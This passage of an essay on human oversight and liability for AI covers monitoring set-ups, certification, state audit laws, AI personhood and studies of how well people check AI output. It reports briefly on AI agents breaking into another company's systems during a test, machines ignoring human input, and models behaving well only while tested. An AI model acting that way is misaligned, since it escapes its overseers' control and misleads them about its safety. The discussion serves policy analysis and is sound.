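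Trivial monitoring differs from the others in that the machine never makes a "real query", meaning a question whose answer can change the set of possible outputs. Stopping the machine does not count. The bank's engineer can only approve or reject each change, so she is a trivial monitor, and was one even when she caught 80% of the harmful changes. The model describes how much influence a person has, not whether her answers are good.

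Chiodo and colleagues argue that the law should push companies towards involved interaction, in which the machine asks a person questions as it works. The person learns something about what the machine is doing from each question, so one large opaque process becomes several smaller ones. The questions can also be easier to answer than the final result is to check. Twenty yes-or-no questions have more than a million possible combinations of answers, and answering them one at a time is much easier than choosing from a list of every combination.

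At the bank, the AI system might prompt the engineer to specify which loans a change should affect, or whether existing customers should keep their old rate. She could answer without reading any code. She would still need a way to confirm that the system had followed her answers because, as Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge, a machine can request input and then ignore it. They suggest that more interaction could have kept SCHUFA's scores from becoming automatic decisions. This would have worked only if the staff had known enough to disagree with a score.

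The set-ups also differ in how easy it is to assign responsibility. With trivial monitoring or endpoint action, the person makes a clear choice at the end, so a court can easily connect her with the result. In an involved interaction, a record of the questions and answers makes the process easier to explain, but it is harder to tell which answer or calculation led to the harm. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between explanation and responsibility unavoidable.

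That seems too strong. If the bank keeps the record, it can sometimes rerun the process with one answer changed and see whether the harm disappears. The simpler set-ups can also seem clearer than they are. The engineer's signature is easy to find, but it does not show that she could have prevented the harm. Chiodo and colleagues themselves worry about scapegoats, and do not want the person in any of these set-ups to take all the blame.

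They suggest that courts look to British mesothelioma cases when the causes of a harm are hard to separate. Mesothelioma is a cancer caused by asbestos, and workers who had breathed in asbestos at several employers could not prove which exposure had made them ill. In 2006 the House of Lords held each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. Parliament reversed that rule for mesothelioma within three months by making each responsible employer liable for the whole loss, so the precedent supports full liability at least as well as proportional shares. Shares would also be hard to calculate for AI. A court can estimate how many years someone worked with asbestos, but it has no comparable way to measure how much an engineer's seventh answer contributed to a faulty change.

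### The pace of AI research

The limit on delegation could also apply to AI research. A developer that accepted it would let AI systems do only as much of the work on their successors as its researchers could understand. The AI Act does not require this, because AI research is not one of its eight high-risk areas.

In 2026 the "Pacing the Frontier" letter and "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. A slower pace could give researchers time to understand what they are building. But someone could support it for other reasons, such as giving governments time to legislate, without accepting that people should delegate only what they understand. A developer could also break that rule while moving slowly, if nobody could follow the little work its AI systems did, or follow the rule while moving fast, if its tools for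 checking that work improved as quickly as the systems.

### What the limit would cost

The main drawback of the limit is that people would have to give up systems that do better than anyone who could check them. Suppose the improved version of the bank's system makes one harmful change in 20,000. Even though the engineer catches only 10% of the harmful changes, the average cost to borrowers is $4.50 per change, compared with $10 for the older version, which she could follow. Over 10,000 changes, a bank that insisted on the older version would cost its borrowers an extra $55,000 on average. Likewise, if a hospital turned down the diagnostic system Perrault imagines, its doctors would understand their diagnoses but would misdiagnose patients more often.

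Defenders of the limit can reply that the bank does not know the true rate of harmful changes. At one in 20,000, it should expect only five in 100,000 changes, and it can count only those that come to light. Borrowers may notice if their interest doubles, but not if it is a few cents too high. The next version of the system may also make different mistakes, so a good record for this version is weaker evidence about the next. This reply is strong for errors that stay hidden or that nobody can undo, but much weaker where mistakes soon become obvious and the bank can correct them, because the bank can then learn how safe the system is without understanding it.

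Some evidence also supports keeping people who can still judge a system's work. The World Economic Forum's article cites a study of more than 32,000 medical scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool about 2% of the time and were right in nearly nine in ten of those cases. A hospital that let this skill lapse would lose several hundred good corrections over the same number of scans. But these radiologists could see what the tool had missed, so the study does not justify refusing a system whose mistakes they could not recognise.

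### Swarms of agents

If the rule means that someone must follow every step, it rules out large groups of AI agents. If 500 agents each take 40 steps an hour, and each step takes 30 seconds to review, the bank would need about 167 people doing nothing but reviewing. They would probably approve most steps without thinking.

Spreading the review among many people creates another difficulty, because a reviewer can understand her own step without knowing what it is part of. Krook describes AI agents that hire people through online platforms to do physical tasks. He compares such an agent to the mastermind in a heist film, who tells each member only what they need to know. One person might rent a van and another photograph a building, and neither would have reason to object. In the same way, 167 reviewers could each approve a harmless-looking step in a harmful plan.

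The rule would be more workable if it relied on limits set in advance, as Baum and colleagues recommend for agents. The bank could let its agents read loan records and draft changes, but give them no way to move money or alter a live contract. A manager can understand those limits and answer for them, and she can add agents without adding reviewers.

The manager then depends on the limits holding. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, so a developer cannot assume that agents will stay within the limits it sets. Limits on each agent's powers also do not determine what the agents might do together. The European Commission's draft guidelines address this by classifying linked agents as a single system if their combined purpose is high-risk. To answer for the swarm, a manager would likewise have to know what it could do as a whole, and she might be no better at judging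 that than the engineer is at judging the code.

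## The case for certifying systems or making them legal persons

Keeping a named person answerable and limiting delegation both require a human who can judge the AI system, or at least how well others supervise it. Two other proposals don't require such a person. In one, a regulator certifies the system, as it would a new drug, and nobody supervises its individual decisions afterwards. In the other, the law makes the system a legal person, which people it harms can sue.

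### Three answers for 2075

Perrault describes both proposals in his 2026 essay. He starts with the doctor who certifies a diagnosis she doubts. She has little reason to challenge it, because acting on her doubts would make her patients worse off on average. Perrault expects similar cases in other work. A self-driving taxi might look reckless to anyone watching and still be safer than its rivals. A customer service agent might be kind to some customers and rude to others, yet leave customers more satisfied overall.

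Perrault considers three outcomes. If a diagnostic system missed a cancer, they would work roughly like this:

| Outcome | Who answers | What the patient can do |
|---|---|---|
| A supervisor answers | The doctor or the hospital | Sue them |
| The AI system answers | The system, which has a bank account and pays for its own computing | Sue the system for negligence |
| A regulator certifies the system | The developer, if it was fraudulent or negligent in getting approval, or the hospital, if it entered the wrong data | Otherwise, only campaign for the regulator to withdraw the certificate |

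If the regulator still required someone to monitor a certified system, that person would be accountable only for the monitoring. This would suit the bank's engineer, who could truthfully say she had monitored the system as instructed and would not have to vouch for changes she cannot follow.

### How a drug gets approved

In the United States, a company usually tests a new drug on people in three phases. It first gives the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. It then tries it on up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. Finally, it compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the results and approves the drug for particular uses. The company must keep reporting side effects, and the FDA can later demand new warnings or withdraw approval.

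None of this requires anyone to know how the drug works. Doctors had prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. The trials are a form of assurance, which is evidence from tests, audits, proofs or a track record that something is safe, even if no one follows its reasoning.

A regulator could test the bank's AI system in a similar way. Suppose the standard is no more than one harmful change in 2,000. A system with exactly that rate would have about a 5% chance of making 6,000 changes without a harmful one, since (1 − 1/2,000)^6,000 ≈ 0.05. So a run of that length would be good evidence that the system meets the standard. For a standard of one in 20,000, the run would have to be about 60,000 changes.

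The comparison with drugs is weaker in two respects. Researchers running a drug trial can count deaths and recoveries, but someone testing lending software has to recognise harmful changes, and a reviewer who misses 90% of them would pass almost anything. A drug also stays the same after approval, whereas a developer may update an AI system every month, and each version might need another 6,000 changes. The FDA already authorises AI-based medical devices and lets their makers submit a plan for future updates, then carry them out without applying again. That works for changes the maker can describe in advance, but it is less suitable for a system that rewrites itself in ways nobody planned.

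### What a patient can still do

Perrault writes that patients harmed by an approved drug seek recourse mainly through the regulator, but he adds that complying with regulations is rarely a full defence. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician had lost her forearm after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug. The FDA had approved the drug's warning label, but the US Supreme Court upheld a jury award of more than $6 million because the manufacturer could have strengthened the warning on its own. Makers of generic drugs and of some approved medical devices have much more protection from such suits.

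Michigan came closer to what Perrault describes. From 1996 to 2024, its law protected the makers of FDA-approved drugs from product liability claims unless they had withheld or misrepresented information to the FDA or bribed an official. In 2004 a federal appeals court ruled that patients could use the fraud exception only if federal authorities had found fraud, so patients depended on the agency to discover that a company had deceived it.

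Suing the regulator is harder still. The US government is generally immune from claims that its agencies made poor policy judgements, but claims that officials broke specific rules can proceed. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court let the family of a baby who had caught polio from a vaccine pursue a claim that officials had licensed the vaccine without the required test data.

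A compensation fund could help the people whom certification leaves without a claim. The United States has one for childhood vaccines, paid for by a tax on each dose. Families do not have to prove that anyone was careless. If the bank's software had a certificate but still cost borrowers an average of $45 per change, a similar fund would need to collect that much for each change. Since the bank saves only $30 per change, it would have to stop using the system or find a safer one. The fund would deter bad systems as well as compensate borrowers, provided the levy reflected each system's record.

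### Audits in Illinois

Legislators have so far been more willing to require audits of AI developers than to approve general-purpose systems one by one. Illinois has gone furthest, with a law that Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the first in the country to require outside audits of large AI developers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law covers developers that build the most advanced models and earned more than $500 million in the previous year, and the audits start in 2028.

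The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, sets out how an audit works. The developer publishes a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using its own models internally. Each year it hires an auditor who has relevant expertise, no financial interest in the company, and a fee that cannot depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, though the developer can restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor reports on the company's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied. The lead auditor signs the report, and the developer publishes a redacted copy.

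The auditor checks whether the company follows its framework and the Act. But the company chooses the thresholds in the framework, so it could pass the audit with thresholds that are too lax. The Act also defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An error that costs borrowers $450,000 is far below that amount.

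The lead auditor is another named person who signs for an AI system. She is in a better position than the bank's engineer because she vouches for procedures and records that people can read. Her position would worsen if the public took her signature to mean that the model itself was safe.

NetChoice (2026), a technology industry group, told Illinois legislators that there are no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods for auditing the safety of such models. This is a serious practical objection, but it applies more to judging whether a company's procedures work than to checking whether the company followed them.

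### California drops a shield for certified AI

California considered giving certified systems something close to the immunity that Perrault imagines. The first version of Senate Bill 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been a defence for anyone sued over injury or property damage caused by a certified system, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

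The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) illustrates the problem with the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety faults and puts the cars on the road anyway. One of the cars kills a pedestrian. The family could sue neither the company nor the developer, and the certifier would at worst lose its designation. The committee's analysis also warns that companies would have a reason not to look for dangers, because their misconduct would not count as intentional if they did not know of the danger. Certifiers competing for customers might lower their standards. The bill's sponsor, a group called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

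The bill's supporters, who included AI academics, argued that independent experts could keep up with the technology better than a government agency. They may be right, and that would be a reason to use outside experts, but it does not show why certification should take away a victim's claim.

The bill's author first agreed to weaken the defence to a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that later versions dropped the presumption too. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026. Audits are voluntary under the new law, and an audit that met the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). This is close to what the Consumer Attorneys of California, who had opposed the bill, said courts could already do. A developer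 can use the audit as evidence that it was careful, which the victim can dispute.

A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, auditors must register before selling audits of compliance with the state's AI laws, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must be independent of the companies they audit, and the public can report misconduct.

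### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a safety accord that sets out four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses both, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

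Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to develop standards together. The accord is also voluntary. At the hearing Krishnan covered, Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the White House's description of it as "morally binding" because a company could decide to stop being bound. The board committee may still be useful in a lawsuit, because a director who ignored an auditor's warning could hardly claim later not to have known about the problem.

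An annual audit may come too late for a company whose models change every few weeks. In his essay calling for a slower pace, Amodei also committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this. Embedded evaluators can see test results while staff are still deciding how to respond. But they may come to depend on the company's goodwill for access, and a promise of access does not by itself give them the power to stop anything.

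### Safety cases

OpenAI has proposed using safety cases, a method from other dangerous industries. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain began to require them from offshore oil operators after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The company has to make the argument, and a regulator or outside reviewer looks for flaws in it.

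Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument that an AI developer could make:

- The system is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- The system might be able to, but controls such as monitoring and restricted access would prevent it.
- The system could cause a catastrophe despite the controls, but would behave well.
- Credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe.

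The list runs roughly from arguments suited to weaker systems to those suited to stronger ones. An outside reviewer can examine tests showing that a model cannot do something dangerous, but the fourth argument requires her to decide whether to trust the AI advisers, which may be no easier than judging the system itself.

A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft, and the defence company QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the work was full of errors and that those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades. Engineers could understand the hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft, but they had not looked carefully enough to find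 it.

### If the auditor is wrong

The new American laws barely address compensation when an auditor approves an unsafe system. Under the Illinois Senate's text, developers face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can seek these fines, for violations such as failing to arrange an audit or breaking the company's own framework. California can remove auditors from its register and refer them to the attorney general, or withdraw their status as approved verifiers. None of these measures compensates the victim, although the Illinois text leaves people's existing legal rights intact.

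A victim suing the auditor would have to use older law, which treats financial losses and injuries differently. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the California Supreme Court held that accountants who audit a company carelessly are generally not liable in negligence to investors who relied on the audit, because one mistake could otherwise expose them to claims from an almost unlimited number of strangers. The bank's borrowers would probably fare no better against an AI auditor, especially since most of them would never have seen her report.

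Injured people have a better chance of holding a certifier liable. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in shoes that carried the *Good Housekeeping* seal, and a California appeals court let her sue the magazine's publisher for endorsing them carelessly. Certifiers can become important defendants when the manufacturer has no money left. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and went into liquidation after regulators discovered the fraud in 2010. The German firm TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality controls. German courts rejected a claim against TÜV, but in 2021 a Paris appeals court found that it had been negligent and owed compensation to some of the women.

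TÜV Rheinland said PIP had deceived it, and its inspectors had not been responsible for testing the implants themselves. An auditor of AI systems could make a similar defence if a developer hid test results, or if the model behaved well only during testing. Lawmakers therefore need to decide what the auditor is promising. If she promises only that the company followed its procedures, she should seldom be liable for what the model does, and the developer should not be able to treat her report as proof of safety.

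### Companies, ships and electronic persons

Supporters of legal personhood for AI usually begin with the example of companies. A company has no body or feelings, but it can own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued. The law treats it as a person because this is useful. Maritime law similarly allows a claimant to sue a ship and have a court sell it to pay the debt, even if the owner is abroad.

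The idea behind making an AI system a legal person is that it would hold enough money or insurance to pay for the harm it does. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for repairing any damage they cause, along with options such as compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The Commission never proposed electronic personhood, and by 2020 the Parliament itself had come to oppose legal personality for AI.

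Personhood is most attractive when a system has no traceable owner. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo and colleagues (2025) treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can assign separately. A court could then sanction an identifiable AI system for breaking a contract without anyone deciding whether the system is conscious or deserves a vote.

Perrault sees another advantage in legal personhood, since institutions already treat people as black boxes that respond to incentives. An employer can reward good work without reading the employee's mind. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that AI systems able to own property and make contracts would have something to lose by attacking humans. Both arguments depend on AI systems caring about keeping what they own. A fine would not deter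 a system that didn't care about money, and training it to care might create new dangers. Perrault himself worries that an AI person could become a trillionaire with enormous influence over society.

### The people behind the AI person

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant reply in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017) that the law could make an AI system a person but should not. They fear that people would use such systems to escape their own liabilities, and that there would be no effective way to hold an AI person to account if it violated others' rights.

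They cite the International Tin Council, through which governments tried to support the price of tin. It collapsed in 1985 with debts of hundreds of millions of pounds. The English courts held that the Council was a separate legal person, so its creditors could not recover the money from the governments that had created it.

The bank could do the same with its lending software. Over 10,000 changes, the system saves the bank $300,000 and costs borrowers $450,000 on average. If the bank had to pay for the harm, it would lose $150,000, so it would switch the system off. But if the system were a legal person whose only assets were $50,000 provided by the bank, borrowers could collect at most that amount, and the bank would still gain $250,000.

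Legislators could require the system to hold more money or carry liability insurance, and courts could make the bank pay if it had set up the AI person to evade its debts. These measures would help, but the more of the loss they shift back to the bank, the less difference personhood makes, because the borrowers could have sued the bank without it.

Companies also differ from AI systems in that they act through people. A court can question a company's directors about what they knew, disqualify them or send them to prison. If an AI system with no humans in charge were made a legal person, the court would have nobody to question.

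*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, suggests a middle position in which the law gives AI agents duties without rights or full personhood. Developers would have to design agents to refuse illegal orders, much as a human employee should. Courts would then have a standard for judging an agent's conduct, but humans would still own any property and owe any debts.

The US states of Idaho and Utah have passed laws against AI personhood. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would do the same, and would also bar AI systems from owning property and make their owners or users responsible for harm. Such laws prevent the bank's manoeuvre, but they don't help someone harmed by a system whose owner can't be found, which is the case where personhood could help most.

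### Can a court find a system negligent?

Perrault's AI doctor can be liable for negligence, but one of his readers asked how anyone would prove it. Proof would require a human expert to review what the system did. If an expert can do that, the reader argued, a human supervisor could have stayed in charge, and there was no need to make the AI a legal person.

The second part of this objection does not account for the time available after an event. The NTSB published its report on the crash in Tempe about twenty months after an event that had lasted six seconds. Its investigators could work out what the car's software had done, which no driver could have worked out at the wheel. A court also has more time than an overseer, so it may be able to judge an AI system's work even if the overseer could not when approving it.

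A court does not always need to know how a system reached its result. A judge can decide whether a driver was going too fast without examining his brain. Similarly, if a bank's software raises the rate on a loan from the agreed 6% to 9%, an expert can say that no competent programmer would have made that change, even if the code is obscure.

A missed cancer is a harder case. Suppose the system misses one cancer in 100 and doctors miss three. The system is better on average, but that does not settle whether it should have found a particular patient's cancer. The patient's lawyers could run the same scan through ten rival systems. If nine of them found the cancer, that would be some evidence that the first system had fallen below a reasonable standard, even if nobody could explain why it missed the cancer. The evidence would be weaker if the nine had been trained on results from similar scans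 that were not available when the first system was built, or if they also raised many false alarms. The comparison would also require the hospital to have kept the scan and the exact version of the system that read it.

If an AI system misses a cancer, no rival system finds it, and no expert can say what the system should have done differently, the patient cannot show negligence. A court could still make the system pay, but that would be strict liability, which the developer or the hospital could bear without making the software a legal person.

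Certification copes better with this problem because the court examines how the system was approved. It may be unable to follow the diagnosis, but it can read the developer's test reports and ask whether staff left out bad results, tested on too few patients or ignored a warning, which experts can judge even when they cannot judge the system itself. If the developer tested honestly and carefully, however, a patient whose cancer the system missed has no negligence claim against the developer. Under Perrault's version of certification, she would have to rely on a compensation fund, if there was one.

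## How well people can check the work of AI systems

The bank engineer's catch rates of 80% and 10% are hypothetical, but researchers have measured how well people check AI systems. People check well when they are better at the task than the system is or when a mistake makes something visibly fail, but badly when a wrong answer looks like a right one. Even then, they often feel confident.

A reviewer can miss a mistake because she has too little time, because her attention lapses, or because she couldn't recognise it even with unlimited time. An employer needs to know which, because extra time won't help a reviewer who cannot judge the output. Few studies separate these causes.

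### People and AI against the better of the two

The broadest evidence comes from experiments that compare people alone, AI alone, and people using AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as the bank's engineer does. The analysis measures differences in performance in standard deviations (Hedges' g), so that results from different tasks can be compared. On average, people using AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

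The average combines two opposite results. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI alone outperformed people, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a team that ran the same experiment on different tasks. In classifying photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Someone who is right only 55% of the time has little basis for deciding when to overrule a more accurate system.

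This is awkward for human oversight, because an organisation has most reason to buy an AI system for work that the system does better than its staff. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 doctors that found something similar. Doctors who could consult a language model scored a median of 76% on written diagnostic cases, against 74% for those who could not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

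Most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis used older kinds of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss does not appear in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. A much larger successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), suggests that the loss persists with newer AI. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few experiments measured the AI by itself, and those that did may be unusual.

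AI agents also did most of the work on the new analysis. They found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each of three stages. They call this a "sanity check" and want larger, independent checks.

### Automation bias

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error that result from automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. The engineer would do this if she worked out the interest herself, saw that her figure differed from the AI system's and approved the change anyway. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine did not prompt her, as the engineer would if she never opened a file because the system's summary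 did not mention it.

Wrong suggestions from an AI system can greatly reduce even specialists' accuracy. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced group rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. These radiologists could read mammograms, so many of their mistakes came from the suggestions rather than a lack of skill.

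*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another simulation, with 223 health professionals, in which correct advice helped a great deal but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. The same review article reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to check. A system whose work grows harder to follow could therefore weaken human checking in two ways, because reviewers can detect fewer errors and also try less hard to find them.

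Training seems to give people some protection against automation bias. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, those with more training had about one-eleventh the odds of showing this bias. This very large effect comes from a very small sample, and the residents judged written descriptions instead of images.

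### Watching for something that almost never happens

Attention also fades when there is little to find. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed submarines. He had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. Psychologists call this loss of vigilance, and it affects even people who are trying to do well.

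People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people who searched cluttered images for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. The harmful changes that the bank's engineer looks for are rarer still. If one change in 2,000 is harmful and she reads 30 a day, she sees a harmful one about every 67 working days.

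Overseers also have good reason to check a reliable system less. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its work without much thought. One had checked carefully at first, then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others checked less when they were in a hurry or the task did not matter much. That can be sensible, but some of them realised only afterwards that they had not been checking, usually because something had gone visibly wrong.

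### Mistakes that pass the tests

Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes contained a defect that made an automatic check fail, and sometimes contained a "silent" defect that passed every check. Participants readily found faults when a check failed, but they often missed the silent ones while feeling highly confident.

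Some participants ran only general checks that could not have exposed the defect. Others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. More time might have helped the first group think of the right test, but it would do less for the second. The study also shows why activity is a poor measure of oversight, since a participant could click, scroll and run code without testing the part that was wrong.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that even a full record of an agent's actions may not help much. The paper reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. In the first, participants at a large technology firm asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer, although the agent listed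 its steps and kept screenshots. Participants found the record too long and repetitive to review comfortably.

The researchers then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors considerably faster with it (Hedges' g = −0.65 for time), but their accuracy hardly changed (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right (g = 0.85). These estimates are rough because the study had only 12 participants. Still, a bank that judged such a display by its engineers' speed or confidence would think its oversight had improved, even though the display had mostly just made reviewers faster.

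People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had approached the task reasonably. A manager might judge a trusted colleague this way, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread one price.

### Code review when output doubles

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most research on oversight for using artificial checking tasks. Researchers can study real work at software companies, because these record who reviewed each change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests, within a year. Pull requests are proposed changes that colleagues can review before merging them into the software,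 and the data cover 196,212 of them.

| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a human reviewer's written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
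| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment, which suggests a shortage of time. The figures imply that, in total, people commented on about 1.7 times as many changes as before. But about nine times as many changes had no human reviewer at all.

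There is no sign that quality collapsed. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people no longer looked for, or perhaps human comments had never stopped many serious faults. But someone has to notice a fault before the change can be reverted, and small overcharges like those at the bank might never be noticed. He and colleagues treat their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they cannot rule out hidden harms. They also studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on what its developers spent on it.

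Data from elsewhere are mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI were reviewed by a person other than the author, and the share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. That gap disappears when results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that it comes from a few prolific people. Among what the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to 40% counting only projects that stayed active throughout.

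*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI in open-source projects closed without any explicit review. However, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five coding agents it studied drew more comments than those written by people, although they also merged faster. So when developers do review AI's work, they do not simply approve it.

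### Michigan's fraud accusations

The audit of Michigan's MIDAS system found that 93% of fraud accusations were wrong without human review and 44% were wrong with it.

To reduce the share of false accusations from 93% to 44%, reviewers would have to catch about 94% of the false ones, even if they let every true one stand. Out of 100 accusations, 93 of them false, they could leave only five or six false ones standing alongside the seven true ones. The bank's engineer did not reach that rate even at her best. More likely, the accusations that reached a person were sounder to begin with, and review achieved less than the figures suggest.

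In either case, well over a third of the people whom a human reviewer helped to accuse had done nothing wrong. Many of these mistakes could have been detected without rare skill. For example, the software spread a worker's earnings evenly over a whole quarter, so someone who had worked for a few weeks and then lawfully claimed benefits could appear to have hidden income. A reviewer with enough time and a reason to doubt the system could have found this out by asking the employer which weeks the person had worked, even without knowing how the system worked.

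### Whether doctors lose the skill

An overseer who can judge a system's work at first might lose that ability through lack of practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen.

In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. If a decline in the doctors' skill caused the whole difference, about one in 17 of the patients they examined afterwards had an adenoma that they missed but would previously have found.

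But the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or not, so different kinds of patients in the second period, or the season, may have affected the result. The size of the fall is also uncertain, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Among the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% at the start, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and then fell to 36.3% without it, but after adjusting for differences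 between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting gain.

The Norwegian results make a large, general loss of skill less likely, but they do not refute the Polish ones. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error still allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Skill may also fade in some clinics and not in others, depending on how long doctors use the AI and how much they rely on it. Neither study tested whether doctors could tell when the AI was wrong, but a doctor who finds fewer growths on her own will presumably notice fewer of those the AI misses.

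### Where people check well

Some work is much easier to check than to do. A lawyer can look up a citation in five minutes, and the Tempe safety driver could have seen a pedestrian by watching the road. The bank's engineer may check a code change better by running it on copies of old loans than by reading it. A wrong rate would show up at once, even if the code were hard to understand. She would still miss a fault that affects only loans unlike the ones she tried.

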